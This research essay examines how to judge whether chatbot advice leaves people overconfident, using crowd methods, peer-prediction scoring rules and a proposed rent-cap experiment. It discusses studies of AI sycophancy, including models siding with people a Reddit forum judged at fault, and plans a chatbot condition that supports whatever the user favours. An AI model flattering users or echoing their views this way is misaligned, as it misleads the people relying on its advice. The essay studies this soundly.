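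These assumptions are demanding. The crowd must be very large. Everyone must start from the same common knowledge, then receive private evidence that is independent of other people's, given the truth. They must also know how the vote would split in each possible world, and use Bayes' rule. Some departures do little harm. The method still works if people predict the vote in the world they consider more likely. The economist Aurélien Baillon notes in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that if people have no idea what others think and all predict 50%, the method gives the same answer as a majority vote.

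The method can fail badly if a minority is confident for bad reasons. Suppose 10% of people believe that the moon landings were faked and expect 30% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 7.5%, below the actual 10%, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. Prelec acknowledges in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be very wrong, but argues that the method suits the many situations in which better-informed people also know what less-informed people will say.

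### How well the method has worked

The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction in errors ranged from 14% on general knowledge to 48% on state capitals.

The choice of questions favoured the method. Every question about capitals asked about the state's largest city, which invites the mistake of assuming that a large city is the capital, as people do with Philadelphia. For the general knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in earlier trials. The 21.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the method would help on questions not selected this way.

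The art prices show how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. Professionals know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so each leans toward a low price for an unfamiliar work. A vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by accepting a high price once about 25% of the votes favored it.

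Later tests on future events showed smaller benefits. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the two methods on sports and the 2018 US elections.

| Predictions | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Same games, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
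| 110 election races, online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Same races, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular method did slightly better than the majority among people with tested knowledge, but the largest of these gains came from three or four election races, and they call their findings inconclusive. An earlier football study had reported 174 correct predictions out of 256. Lee, Danileiko and Vi then found a coding error, and their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* reduced the count to 170, which put the method slightly behind the majority. In one game, 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, when the crowd had expected 20% to do so.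 The method chose the Browns because of this two-point difference, and they lost.

Nobody knows who will win a football game before it is played, so there may be no well-informed minority to find. Predicting whether this city's rents will be lower in three years is more like that. The question of whether rent caps reduced building in other cities is more like the Philadelphia question, since some people have read the research and know that most others haven't.

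### What "correct" could mean

Prelec and colleagues say their method could also be used where nobody can check the answer, such as questions about artistic merit, legal disputes or what would have happened under a different public policy. They didn't test it on such questions. Their art study asked about market prices, which have a known answer. Participants also gave each work a thumbs up or thumbs down, but the paper doesn't use those ratings.

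For a question about what would have happened, "correct" has its ordinary meaning, even though nobody can observe what didn't happen. In law, the correct answer might be the one that statutes and precedents best support, and lawyers have evidence about this that other people lack. It might instead be what a court will decide, which is a forecast. For artistic merit, "correct" could mean matching the judgement of informed critics, a work's reputation in a century, or a quality independent of anyone's opinion.

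The proof requires the votes to depend on which answer is correct. If expressivists are right that calling a rent cap fair mainly expresses an attitude, people may not have two possible worlds to reason about, one where the cap is fair and one where it isn't. The method would still produce an answer. Suppose 55% of residents think the cap is fair but are reluctant to say so in public, and residents predict, on average, that only 40% think so. "Fair" is surprisingly popular, but this may show only that residents misjudged their neighbours' opinions.

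Elsewhere in the paper, Prelec and colleagues claim only that the method gives the best answer "in light of available evidence", which may be false if that evidence is misleading. They suggest putting this condition into the question. For the rent cap, researchers could ask whether current evidence makes it more likely than not that the cap does more good than harm. They would then compare the voter's confidence with what the crowd's combined evidence supports, not with the truth.

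### Judging confidence after advice

To apply this to AI advice, researchers could write many definite claims about housing and record people's confidence in each before and after they talk to a chatbot. A separate crowd would give its answers and predictions without the chatbot, and the researchers would treat its answers as the answer key. If participants' average confidence rose from 70% to 85% but they still agreed with the crowd on only 70% of claims, the rise would look unfounded.

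The crowd's mistakes would distort the comparison. Suppose the crowd is right on 80% of claims and its mistakes are independent of the participants'. Someone who is right on 90% of claims and 90% confident in each will agree with the crowd on only 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). She is perfectly calibrated but looks overconfident by 16 points. Methods that score one person against others have to correct for this. A participant who shares the crowd's mistakes can look better calibrated than she is.

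The crowd's answer also doesn't show how confident she should be. Suppose 100 people are each right 70% of the time and split 60 to 40. If their errors were independent, the majority would be almost certain to be right. But if their errors are so correlated that the 100 people count as only nine independent ones, the margin of 20 votes counts as fewer than two, and the probability falls to roughly 83%. Researchers can't measure people's accuracy or the correlation of their errors on contested questions, because both require the correct answers. They have to estimate both from similar questions whose answers they know.

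### When the crowd has asked the same AI

Suppose each person copies the same AI's answer with probability c, and otherwise makes an independent error of the same typical size. Two people then share an error only if both copied, so the correlation of their errors is c². If 10% of people copy, a crowd of 100 counts as about 50 independent people. If 30% copy, it counts as about ten, and if half copy, about four.

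Using different chatbots may not help much. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such models count as 1.2. Part of this correlation would arise among any forecasters, since an event that nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem when nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine counted as about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The answer key in Kohli's study was itself the majority view of 100 people.)

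Shared advice can also make the surprisingly popular method fail. In the Philadelphia model, 67% vote yes and the average prediction is 81%. A chatbot then wrongly tells everyone that Philadelphia is the capital, and two-thirds of the people who would have voted no switch to yes. They also start to predict what other yes voters predict. The yes vote rises to 89% but the average prediction rises only to 84%, so the method now wrongly chooses "yes". If everyone realised that the others had asked the same chatbot, and so predicted a yes vote of 95%, the method would choose "no" again. The result therefore depends on what people believe about one another's use of AI.

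AI advice can move many people's answers in the same direction. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, reading an AI reply raised the share of opinions on the AI's side from 50% to about 65%. If everyone in an evenly divided crowd read the same reply, a similar shift would create a majority of nearly two to one, and that majority would reflect only which side the AI had taken.

Other measurements of convergence are less direct. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that AI use made people's creative work slightly more alike. But similar stories are weak evidence of similar political opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) studied political opinions, including views on facial recognition and on work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.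 After group discussion, the most extreme opinions in each group moved closest together when members had prepared by reflecting with an AI. The AI did not push opinions in a particular direction compared with the other conditions, so people may have converged because they understood one another better.

Spiro also looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts had moved toward what the models would later predict, but both had moved toward the actual outcomes, which explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had less reason to copy them than most people do.

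Shared advice can make a crowd more accurate. In a cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that AI help during the task raised individual accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% and the majority's accuracy from 70.5% to 82.6%. People's remaining errors overlapped less, and the majority's accuracy came closer to what it would have been if people had erred independently. An accurate AI can remove mistakes that people already share. The researchers could tell that accuracy had improved only because they knew the correct diagnoses. On a contested question, people could end up agreeing to the same extent whether the AI corrected a common mistake or spread a new one.

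Researchers can protect a crowd's answers from an AI's influence by collecting them before anyone consults it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach on questions with known answers. They collected a human judgement and an AI judgement separately and, when the two disagreed, asked a second person to decide. This was more accurate in every dataset than showing people the AI's advice first. For contested questions, asking people first also records what they thought without the AI. It can't undo the influence of earlier conversations, so researchers should ask whether people have already discussed the topic with a chatbot.

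### A forum's verdict as a moral standard

For moral questions, researchers sometimes treat a majority verdict as the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues did this with r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other members say who was at fault. They counted how often AI models sided with people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

The majority on an English-language forum comes from people who chose to visit it and comment on a particular post, and they have heard only one side of the story. A majority verdict also doesn't show how divided the commenters were. If 27 people blame the post's writer and 23 don't, another 50 commenters could easily have reached the opposite verdict, so an AI that sides with the writer isn't necessarily being sycophantic. If 48 of the 50 blame the writer, the AI's approval is much harder to defend.

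Commenters can also read what others have written, and even seeing only a count of opinions affects moral judgement. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, drew 135 dilemmas and 54,827 verdicts from the forum. They asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each, then showed some of them how the forum's verdicts had split, how certain each side had sounded, or both. Participants saw no arguments before they judged each dilemma again.

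| What participants saw | Changed verdict or became less confident | Became more confident, if they could |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others' views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How verdicts had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among people who saw only the split, 27.3% of those in the minority changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. Participants who saw only how certain each side was tended to move toward whichever side sounded surer. When participants saw both, certainty on their own side still helped them hold their view, but certainty on the other side had no clear effect.

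A forum's verdict may therefore depend partly on the order in which people commented, since early comments can influence later ones. In the same way, someone may become surer of her view when a chatbot tells her that most people would agree with her, even if it gives no reasons. Chen and colleagues say that they can't tell from their results whether the revised judgements were better, and that certainty among like-minded people may protect either a sound minority view or a mistaken one.

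Defenders of such baselines can argue that a broad human standard is better than none. If an AI approves of 90% of its users' behaviour, the figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the AI is too lenient or the users behaved well. Comparing it with human verdicts on the same cases shows whether the AI is more lenient than people are. The comparison is useful even if people are sometimes wrong, and more convincing if several different groups, each judging privately, reach similar verdicts.

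The reply works less well for judging one person's confidence. A woman who is 90% sure she was right to refuse her brother a loan may know things about him that strangers don't. Majorities can also be wrong. In the 1950s, most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. A researcher who used that majority as an answer key would have counted confident support for such marriages as overconfidence and recorded an improvement whenever an adviser talked someone out of that support.

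## Scoring one person's confidence against other people's

Crowds make mistakes, so scoring people against the crowd's verdict can make a perfectly calibrated person look overconfident. If researchers know how often the verdict is wrong, they can correct each person's score for those errors. Under certain conditions, they can estimate the error rates from people's answers alone. This method has worked fairly well on forecasting questions, but it is harder to defend on contested questions, where people may agree because they share an outlook.

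### Scores that reward honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if a person gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The Brier score is proper, but some rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. If she reports 1/6, her expected score is 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6, or 0.72. If she reports 0% instead, it is 0.83, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating.

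Even the Brier score stops being proper when the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose researchers score the voter against a randomly chosen resident, who says yes to 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the voter is 95% sure of a claim, the chance that the resident says yes is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%, so she would get her best expected score by reporting 86.5% rather than 95%. If 95% of such claims are true, a chatbot that rightly raised her confidence from 80% to 95% would make her score worse on average.

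### Correcting for the stand-in's mistakes

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this distortion by changing the scores. Let e0 be the chance that the stand-in says yes when the truth is no, and e1 the chance that it says no when the truth is yes. If someone reports a probability p, her Brier score should be (1 − p)² when the truth is yes and p² when it is no. Researchers see only the stand-in's answer, so they need two replacement scores, R(yes) and R(no), that average out correctly in both cases:

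If the truth is yes: (1 − e1) × R(yes) + e1 × R(no) = (1 − p)²

If the truth is no: e0 × R(yes) + (1 − e0) × R(no) = p²

Solving these two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule:

R(yes) = [(1 − e0) × (1 − p)² − e1 × p²] / (1 − e0 − e1)

R(no) = [(1 − e1) × p² − e0 × (1 − p)²] / (1 − e0 − e1)

For the resident above, e0 is 0.2 and e1 is 0.1. If the voter reports 80%, she scores (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64)/0.7 ≈ −0.046 when the resident says yes and (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04)/0.7 ≈ 0.811 when the resident says no.

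| Truth | Chance of scoring −0.046 | Chance of scoring 0.811 | Average | True Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No | 20% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A real Brier score can't be negative, but this one can, because the extra credit for a yes makes up for the times when the resident wrongly says no. The averages match the true scores for every possible report, so people can again expect their best score when they report their true confidence.

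The correction comes from machine learning, where programmers often have to train systems on mislabelled examples. It is easy to apply to scoring confidence because, as Frongillo and Waggoner point out in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, proper scoring rules are the same mathematical objects as the loss functions that measure a system's errors in training.

Correcting the average doesn't remove the noise from individual scores. The voter's two possible scores are 0.60 apart with the true answers but 0.86 apart with this stand-in. If both error rates were 0.4, her scores would be −1.16 and 1.84, which are 3.00 apart. If the error rates add up to 1, the stand-in is "yes" equally often for true and false claims, and the formula divides by zero.

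### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Researchers rarely know e0 and e1, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often people agree. For each participant, the stand-in is a randomly chosen peer's answer. If the peer gave a probability of 70%, the researchers draw a yes with a 70% chance.

Suppose a share t of the claims is true. The chances that one, two or three randomly chosen peers all say yes to a claim are then:

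One peer: t × (1 − e1) + (1 − t) × e0

Two peers: t × (1 − e1)² + (1 − t) × e0²

Three peers: t × (1 − e1)³ + (1 − t) × e0³

Researchers can observe all three rates, which gives them three equations with three unknowns. Suppose one peer says yes to 62% of claims, two peers both say yes to 50.2%, and three all say yes to 44.1%. These figures are consistent with 60% of claims being true, an e0 of 0.2 and an e1 of 0.1. If peers had said yes at random 62% of the time, two would have agreed on yes for only 38% of claims and three for 24%. The method assumes that the extra agreement arises because peers' answers all depend on whether the claim is true.

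The same figures also fit the reverse case, in which 40% of claims are true and peers are usually wrong (e0 = 0.9, e1 = 0.8). Liu and colleagues choose between the two cases by assuming that researchers know whether more than half of the claims are true. Assuming that peers do better than chance would also rule out one case, but nobody can check either assumption on contested questions.

The method also needs at least three peers per claim and many claims of a similar kind, because it applies one pair of error rates to all of them. Most importantly, peers' errors must be independent given the truth. If all the peers had copied the same chatbot, two or three of them would say yes together exactly as often as any one of them said yes. The method would then estimate their error rates as zero and treat the chatbot's answers as correct.

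Some failures of the assumptions can be detected, because Liu and colleagues prove that when the assumptions hold, the first three agreement rates determine all the others. In the example, four peers should all say yes to 39.4% of claims. A clearly higher figure would suggest that peers make more mistakes on some claims than on others. But peers who had all copied one chatbot would pass this check, because their agreement rates would match those of peers who never make mistakes.

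### Other ways to score people against their peers

Computer scientists call this family of methods peer prediction. They designed most of these methods to pay people for answering honestly when nobody can verify the answers, so measuring accuracy was often a secondary aim.

Proxy scoring rules, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, compare a person's probability with another probability instead of a yes or no. The score is the squared gap between the two. If the proxy is right on average, this ranks people as the true Brier score would. When no such proxy exists, the researchers recommend the group's average, m, pushed away from 50%:

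Proxy = m² / [m² + (1 − m)²]

If residents are 70% sure on average that the rent cap does more good than harm, the proxy is 84.5%, and the voter's move from 70% to 85% looks almost perfect. If residents average 60%, the proxy is 69%, and the same move looks like a mistake. People score well under this rule when they are close to a sharpened version of the group's opinion, and the right amount of sharpening depends on how independent the residents' opinions are.

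Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) collects the same answers and predictions as his later surprisingly popular method, but uses them to score people instead of choosing an answer. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share who chose an answer to the share people typically predicted. In the earlier example, where 55% of residents call the cap fair and the typical prediction is 40%, everyone who said "fair" earns log(0.55/0.40), or 0.32, and everyone else earns −0.29. Participants also earn points for predicting other people's answers accurately. The method can reward someone in the minority, but on a yes-or-no question it gives the same score to a person who is 70% sure and one who is 85% sure.

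A third group of scores rewards correlation between people's answers. One of them, correlated agreement, gives credit for matching a peer on the same question more often than expected by chance. Liu and colleagues adapted it to probabilities, but the adapted score is a poor measure of overconfidence. Suppose someone gives 60% to claims she favours and 40% to the rest, and tends to agree with her peers. If she changes these to 90% and 10%, her score quadruples, regardless of how often she is right.

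### How well peer scores identify good judges

Liu and colleagues tested the surrogate rule on 14 datasets with known answers. Seven came from two large forecasting projects, and seven from Prelec and colleagues' tests of the surprisingly popular method. They scored everyone without using the answers, then compared the results with the true Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in nine datasets, more datasets than for any of the four other peer scores they tried. Of the people the surrogate rule placed in the top tenth, 40% belonged there, compared with 10% expected by chance.

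These were favourable conditions. Questions had at least 18 answers on average, and in the forecasting datasets the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions. When the researchers kept only four or five answers per question, the correlations fell but still exceeded 0.5 in more than half of the datasets.

The surrogate scores were also about 20% too low, which made people look more accurate than they were. Liu and Chen's earlier *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018) suggests why by comparing the estimated error rates with the true ones in Prelec and colleagues' data. The table gives four of the seven comparisons, with one error rate for each of the two possible correct answers.

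| Questions | True error rates | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 49% and 15% | 47% and 11% |
| General knowledge | 49% and 45% | 35% and 31% |
| Skin lesions | 29% and 43% | 13% and 29% |
| Art prices | 26% and 67% | 23% and 59% |

Peers were barely better than chance on general knowledge, but the method estimated that they were moderately reliable. This is probably because people shared misconceptions, and the method counts agreement on a misconception as accuracy. The estimates were much better for state capitals, although many people share mistakes about those too. Liu and Chen also found that Bayesian truth serum scores generally didn't reflect differences in people's true performance, but they caution that the comparison may be unfair to the truth serum.

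Peer scores can also help combine forecasts. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five peer scores, using each to pick the best tenth of forecasters, or the best ten if that was more, and averaging only their forecasts. Across the 14 datasets, this gave an average Brier score of about 0.11, compared with 0.145 for averaging everyone's forecasts. (These figures are half those in the paper, which uses Brier's original scale.) The choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

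The approach failed on one of the two sets of art prices. The groups selected as experts based on their peer scores did worse (0.26 to 0.27) than the whole group (0.24) and worse than answering 50% every time (0.25). Peers in this dataset were wrong about most works in one of the two price categories, so agreeing with them was a poor sign of expertise.

Researchers have also used surrogate scores before any answers existed. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which volunteers predicted whether findings from about 3,000 social science publications would hold up if someone repeated the studies. Other teams planned to repeat only about 250 studies, and the results would take a year, so the organisers awarded monthly prizes by surrogate score. Forecasts weighted by these scores correlated strongly with prices in a betting market on the same findings.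 The organisers accept that this correlation doesn't prove they found the real experts, since people in both the survey and the market could have made the same mistakes.

Results from education are less encouraging. When students grade one another's work, teachers may want to reward careful graders without regrading everything themselves. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested whether peer prediction can do this, using a simulated class and real grades from four semesters of a university algorithms course. Standard peer prediction scores were mostly not much better at measuring grading quality than simple baselines, such as a grader's distance from the average grade. The scores that measured quality best were also the easiest for dishonest graders to exploit. Adding a statistical model of how students grade, including each student's tendency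 to be harsh or generous, made some of the scores both better at measuring quality and harder to exploit.

The study didn't include the surrogate rule, but it shows what can go wrong when each person makes few judgements. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. Similarly, a surrogate score is correct on average but can be far off for one person judging ten claims. Most experiments on AI advice are closer to the classroom than to a forecasting tournament, because they collect about that many judgements from each person.

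### Scoring a change of mind

To apply peer scores to AI advice, researchers could record each participant's probability before and after a conversation and score both against the same peer, chosen from a separate group without access to the chatbot. A lower score after the conversation would suggest that the advice helped. With the error rates above, the voter's move from 70% to 85% lowers her score by 0.11 if the peer says yes and raises it by 0.32 if the peer says no. When the method's assumptions hold, these changes average out to the true change in her Brier score.

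Detecting such a change takes many claims. Suppose people raise their confidence from 70% to 85% on claims that are true only 70% of the time, which worsens their true score by 0.0225 on average. The table shows roughly how many independent claims researchers would need for this change to be twice its standard error.

| Answer key | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 |
| Peer with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 | 310 |
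| Peer with error rates of 0.4 and 0.4 | 4,400 |

Researchers evaluating a chatbot rather than one user can divide the claims among many participants. But the figures assume that the researchers know the error rates exactly, and it would be hard to write even 310 independent claims about housing similar enough to share one pair of error rates.

The method can also go wrong on the claims where good advice matters most. Suppose the rent cap does more good than harm, but a common misunderstanding leads 80% of residents to say that it doesn't. On most other claims, residents make mistakes at the usual rates. The 20% who say yes to this one match the share those rates predict for a false claim, so on average the method scores everyone as if this claim were false.

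| Change after the chat | True change in Brier score | Average change in surrogate score |
|---|---|---|
| From 70% to 85% | 0.07 better | 0.23 worse |
| From 70% to 55% | 0.11 worse | 0.19 better |

A chatbot would look harmful if it cleared up the misunderstanding and helpful if it repeated it. Over many claims, the surrogate rule would score a well-informed dissenter fairly if residents' errors were independent and equally common on every claim. But a shared misunderstanding breaks that condition, and researchers without an answer key can't tell which claims it affects.

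This makes it hard to interpret an improvement in peer scores. A chatbot might have given people good evidence, or it might just have told them what most people think.

### Error rates on value questions

For the claim that the rent cap is fair, an error rate is meaningful only if residents can be wrong about it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule requires either an objective truth or a single hidden quality that explains all the agreement between people's answers. Their example is whether an essay is well written, which may have no objective answer but could still depend on a real quality that readers perceive imperfectly.

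A moral realist could say the same of fairness, but the calculation would produce error rates even if residents were responding to something else. Suppose they all support the same party, which favours 60% of a set of housing policies. Each resident independently judges as fair 90% of the policies the party favours and 20% of those it opposes. The agreement rates are then 62%, 50.2% and 44.1%, the same as in the earlier example. The method would again give an e0 of 0.2 and an e1 of 0.1, but these would now measure how often residents depart from their party. If the voter moved toward the party's position after talking to a chatbot, her score would improve.

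Burrell and Schoenebeck discuss a similar risk in grading, where students could learn to agree on superficial features such as typing errors instead of judging the whole essay. A party's position on a housing policy is also easier to recognise than the policy's merits, and people can agree on it without discussion.

Recruiting peers from both sides doesn't solve the problem. If half the residents support one party, half support another, and the two parties disagree about every policy, a randomly chosen resident has a 50% chance of calling any given policy fair. The estimated error rates then add up to 1, and the surrogate rule gives everyone a score of zero, whatever they believed before or after the advice.

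## How to combine the measures in one study

The proxies have different weaknesses, so a study that collects several can use one to detect problems that another misses. How well this works depends on what the chatbots do, when the researchers ask about beliefs, and whether some of the claims do have answers.

### A study of the rent cap

Suppose researchers write 100 claims about the rent cap. Forty can be looked up, such as the claim that the city issued fewer building permits last year than the year before. Twenty are forecasts, such as the claim that the average advertised rent will be lower in six months. The other 40 are contested, including the claim that the cap does more good than harm.

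The researchers recruit 2,000 residents and give each one ten of the claims, in the same proportions. Each resident states a probability for every claim, discusses each claim with a chatbot for about three minutes, and then states the probabilities again. Ten claims is probably near the limit, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants took a median of 60 minutes to make ten decisions and chatted about only six or seven of them.

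A random draw puts 400 residents in each of five groups.

| Group | What happens between the two answers | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | An unrelated task of the same length | Shows how answers drift without advice |
| Ordinary chatbot | A normal conversation | Shows the effect of everyday advice |
| Sycophantic chatbot | It supports whatever the resident favours | Shows the effect of added agreement |
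| Both-sides chatbot | It gives equal numbers of points for and against | Shows what balanced information does |
| Assigned-side chatbot | It argues for or against the claim on a coin toss | Shows whether people follow good arguments further than bad ones |

The sycophantic chatbot must be given the resident's view. Conlon and Schwardmann supplied an opening message that stated the participant's leaning, and participants could edit it. Every chatbot here should get the same kind of message, or the groups will differ in more than the advice. The researchers also need a list of considerations on each side to instruct the both-sides chatbot and to check the other chatbots' responses. Conlon and Schwardmann's list had 201 entries for 30 tasks.

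In their experiment, each person used different chatbots on different tasks. This design is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison, and the effects showed no trend across the ten positions in the sequence. But an AOT questionnaire at the end would reflect all the chatbots at once. I would keep each resident with one chatbot, which is also closer to how people use them, and accept the loss of precision.

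The coin toss matters most for claims with known answers. If residents move 15 points toward the chatbot's side whether it is right or wrong, they are following it without telling good arguments from bad. Jones and colleagues used this method. They warned their students in the consent form to expect some deception and afterwards gave them a full list of the questions with the correct answers. Researchers in the rent study have to do the same at the end of the session, at least for the claims with known answers, so that nobody leaves misled about building permits. Researchers can also tell participants beforehand that the chatbot may try to persuade them. When Costello and colleagues did so, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

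Residents should state their probabilities twice before the advice, once in a short survey a week earlier and once just before the conversation. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how noisy they are and allows the correction to the Martingale Score that Akke and colleagues used. The week's gap makes residents less likely to repeat a remembered number.

The residents also predict how others will answer, which the surprisingly popular method requires. They should do this before the chat, because advice changes these predictions too. Conlon and Schwardmann paid participants 25 cents for a guess within five percentage points of the truth. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned opposite ways made guesses 0.11 standard deviations closer together. The no-chat group supplies the peers for peer scores. With these numbers, 40 of them judge each claim, and random assignment means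 they come from the same population as everyone else.

If residents are right about 70% of the time, researchers need roughly 1,300 judgements in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in overconfidence. The design has 1,600 per group on claims with known answers, which leaves some margin for correlation among each person's four judgements. The study is too small to measure any single resident's overconfidence well.

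A follow-up a few weeks later shows whether the new confidence lasts. Costello and colleagues report that the fall in conspiracy belief in their earlier experiments persisted for two months. In one of those experiments, about 78% of people in both the treated and control groups came back after 12 days, so the rent study might keep around 310 residents per group. Unequal dropout between groups is a bigger danger than dropout overall. In the newer work, 5.1% of people dropped out after starting a conversation about their conspiracy theory, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single written message. When Costello and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, the effect of the conversation was still 12.5 points. The rent study should plan to rerun its analysis under the same assumption.

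### How the question can create the effect

A change between two ratings can come from the wording of the question as well as from the advice. Suppose a language model summarises the voter's opinion as "The cap does more good than harm because it has kept 2,000 families in their homes." If the chatbot then shows her that the true figure is 500, she should give this statement a very low probability, though she may still be 70% sure that the cap does more good than harm. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would wrongly report that her support for the cap had collapsed.

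The timing of the ratings can mislead in a similar way. Writing out the reasons for a belief may expose gaps in it or remind someone how many reasons she has. If she rates her confidence before writing and again after the chat, the difference includes the effect of the writing.

Both problems could have affected the research on conspiracy beliefs. Participants named a theory they believed, listed their evidence, and then rated a statement that a language model had written from their answers. Costello and colleagues tested whether this procedure had produced the result. One group rated the statement before listing any evidence. Another rated a statement that left out their evidence, though the conversation was unchanged.

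| Procedure | Participants | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 |
| Belief rated before listing evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Statement without the person's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |

Neither change made a detectable difference. Starting beliefs were also similar, at 82.5 for people who rated first and 80.5 for those who followed the standard procedure. So the measurement can't explain most of the fall.

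The procedure might still explain some of the effect. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the 11-point effect. With the early rating, the fall could plausibly have been between five points smaller and three points larger than under the standard procedure. That hardly matters for an effect this large, but the agreeable chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments raised extremity by less than three points and certainty by about four, and these comparisons would have missed an artefact of that size. A study of ordinary advice therefore can't rely on them to rule one out. It should fix the wording of every claim in advance, leave reasons out of the wording, and have the no-chat group do any writing that the other groups do.

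Selection can also create false effects, because extreme answers tend to move back toward the average as a result of reporting errors. If true beliefs average 50%, with the same spread of beliefs and errors as in the earlier Martingale Score example, people who report 90% will average about 82% the next time, even without advice. A study that recruited only strong supporters of the cap would record an eight-point fall that could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

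This effect could have affected Jones and colleagues' first experiment. Students' average confidence fell from 91 to 86 on questions chosen because they had been most sure of them, and the 55-point rise came on questions chosen because they had been least sure. Chance errors can't account for a rise that large, but they probably contributed to both changes. Without a group that answered twice without advice, we can't tell how much. Costello and colleagues also selected participants, excluding anyone who rated the theory below 50, but their second experiment included a comparison group. Belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated and by 14.6 after one about the theory.

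The two early reports in the rent study give some protection against measurement error. Researchers can use the report from the week before to sort residents into supporters and opponents, and measure change from the later report, so that errors in the first report don't carry over into the baseline.

### Two bridges to questions with answers

The study includes the forecasts and the claims about building permits because they connect the contested question to ground truth. For these items, researchers can subtract the share of right answers from average confidence to see whether advice made people overconfident.

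Surveys already use checkable claims in this way. *Do opinion leaders know more?* scored 2,022 people on nine statements about agricultural issues and classed 51.7% as overconfident. Nearly a fifth came within five percentage points of perfect calibration. Nine statements are few for judging one person's calibration, however. Someone who is perfectly calibrated and 70% sure of each statement will land within five points only if she gets exactly six right, which happens 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, she would look miscalibrated by chance. Group averages, which the rent study uses, are much more reliable.

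The choice of claims can decide the result. People tend to overestimate themselves on hard questions and underestimate themselves on easy ones. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that would provoke discussion, so they picked ones that students did badly on. In a trial, 90 students averaged 47% accuracy on questions with two options. Questions this hard suit a study of persuasion, but they would make almost any population look overconfident. For the rent study, researchers could draw claims at random from a source they name in advance, such as the city's annual housing report. They should also include as many true claims that support the cap as true claims that weaken the case for it. Otherwise a resident who believes everything favourable to the cap will appear well informed.

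A chatbot may have last year's permit figures, and people who copy it will become more confident and more accurate. It can't look up whether the cap's benefits outweigh its harms. Forecasts are a better match for that question because neither the resident nor the chatbot has the answer, and both have to work from incomplete evidence. Their drawbacks are the wait and the correlation between housing outcomes. If interest rates jump, most of the 20 forecasts may turn out right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent forecasts would.

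Both bridges to the contested claims assume that advice changes calibration on them about as much as it does on the others. Suppose the ordinary chatbot raises confidence by eight points on every kind of claim, and raises the share of right answers by six points on the claims researchers can check. Overconfidence on the checkable claims has then grown by two points. If the assumption holds, it has also grown by about two points on the contested claims. But if the chatbot's advice made people no more accurate on those claims, overconfidence has grown by eight points. The data on contested claims would look the same in both cases.

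### Whether calibration carries over

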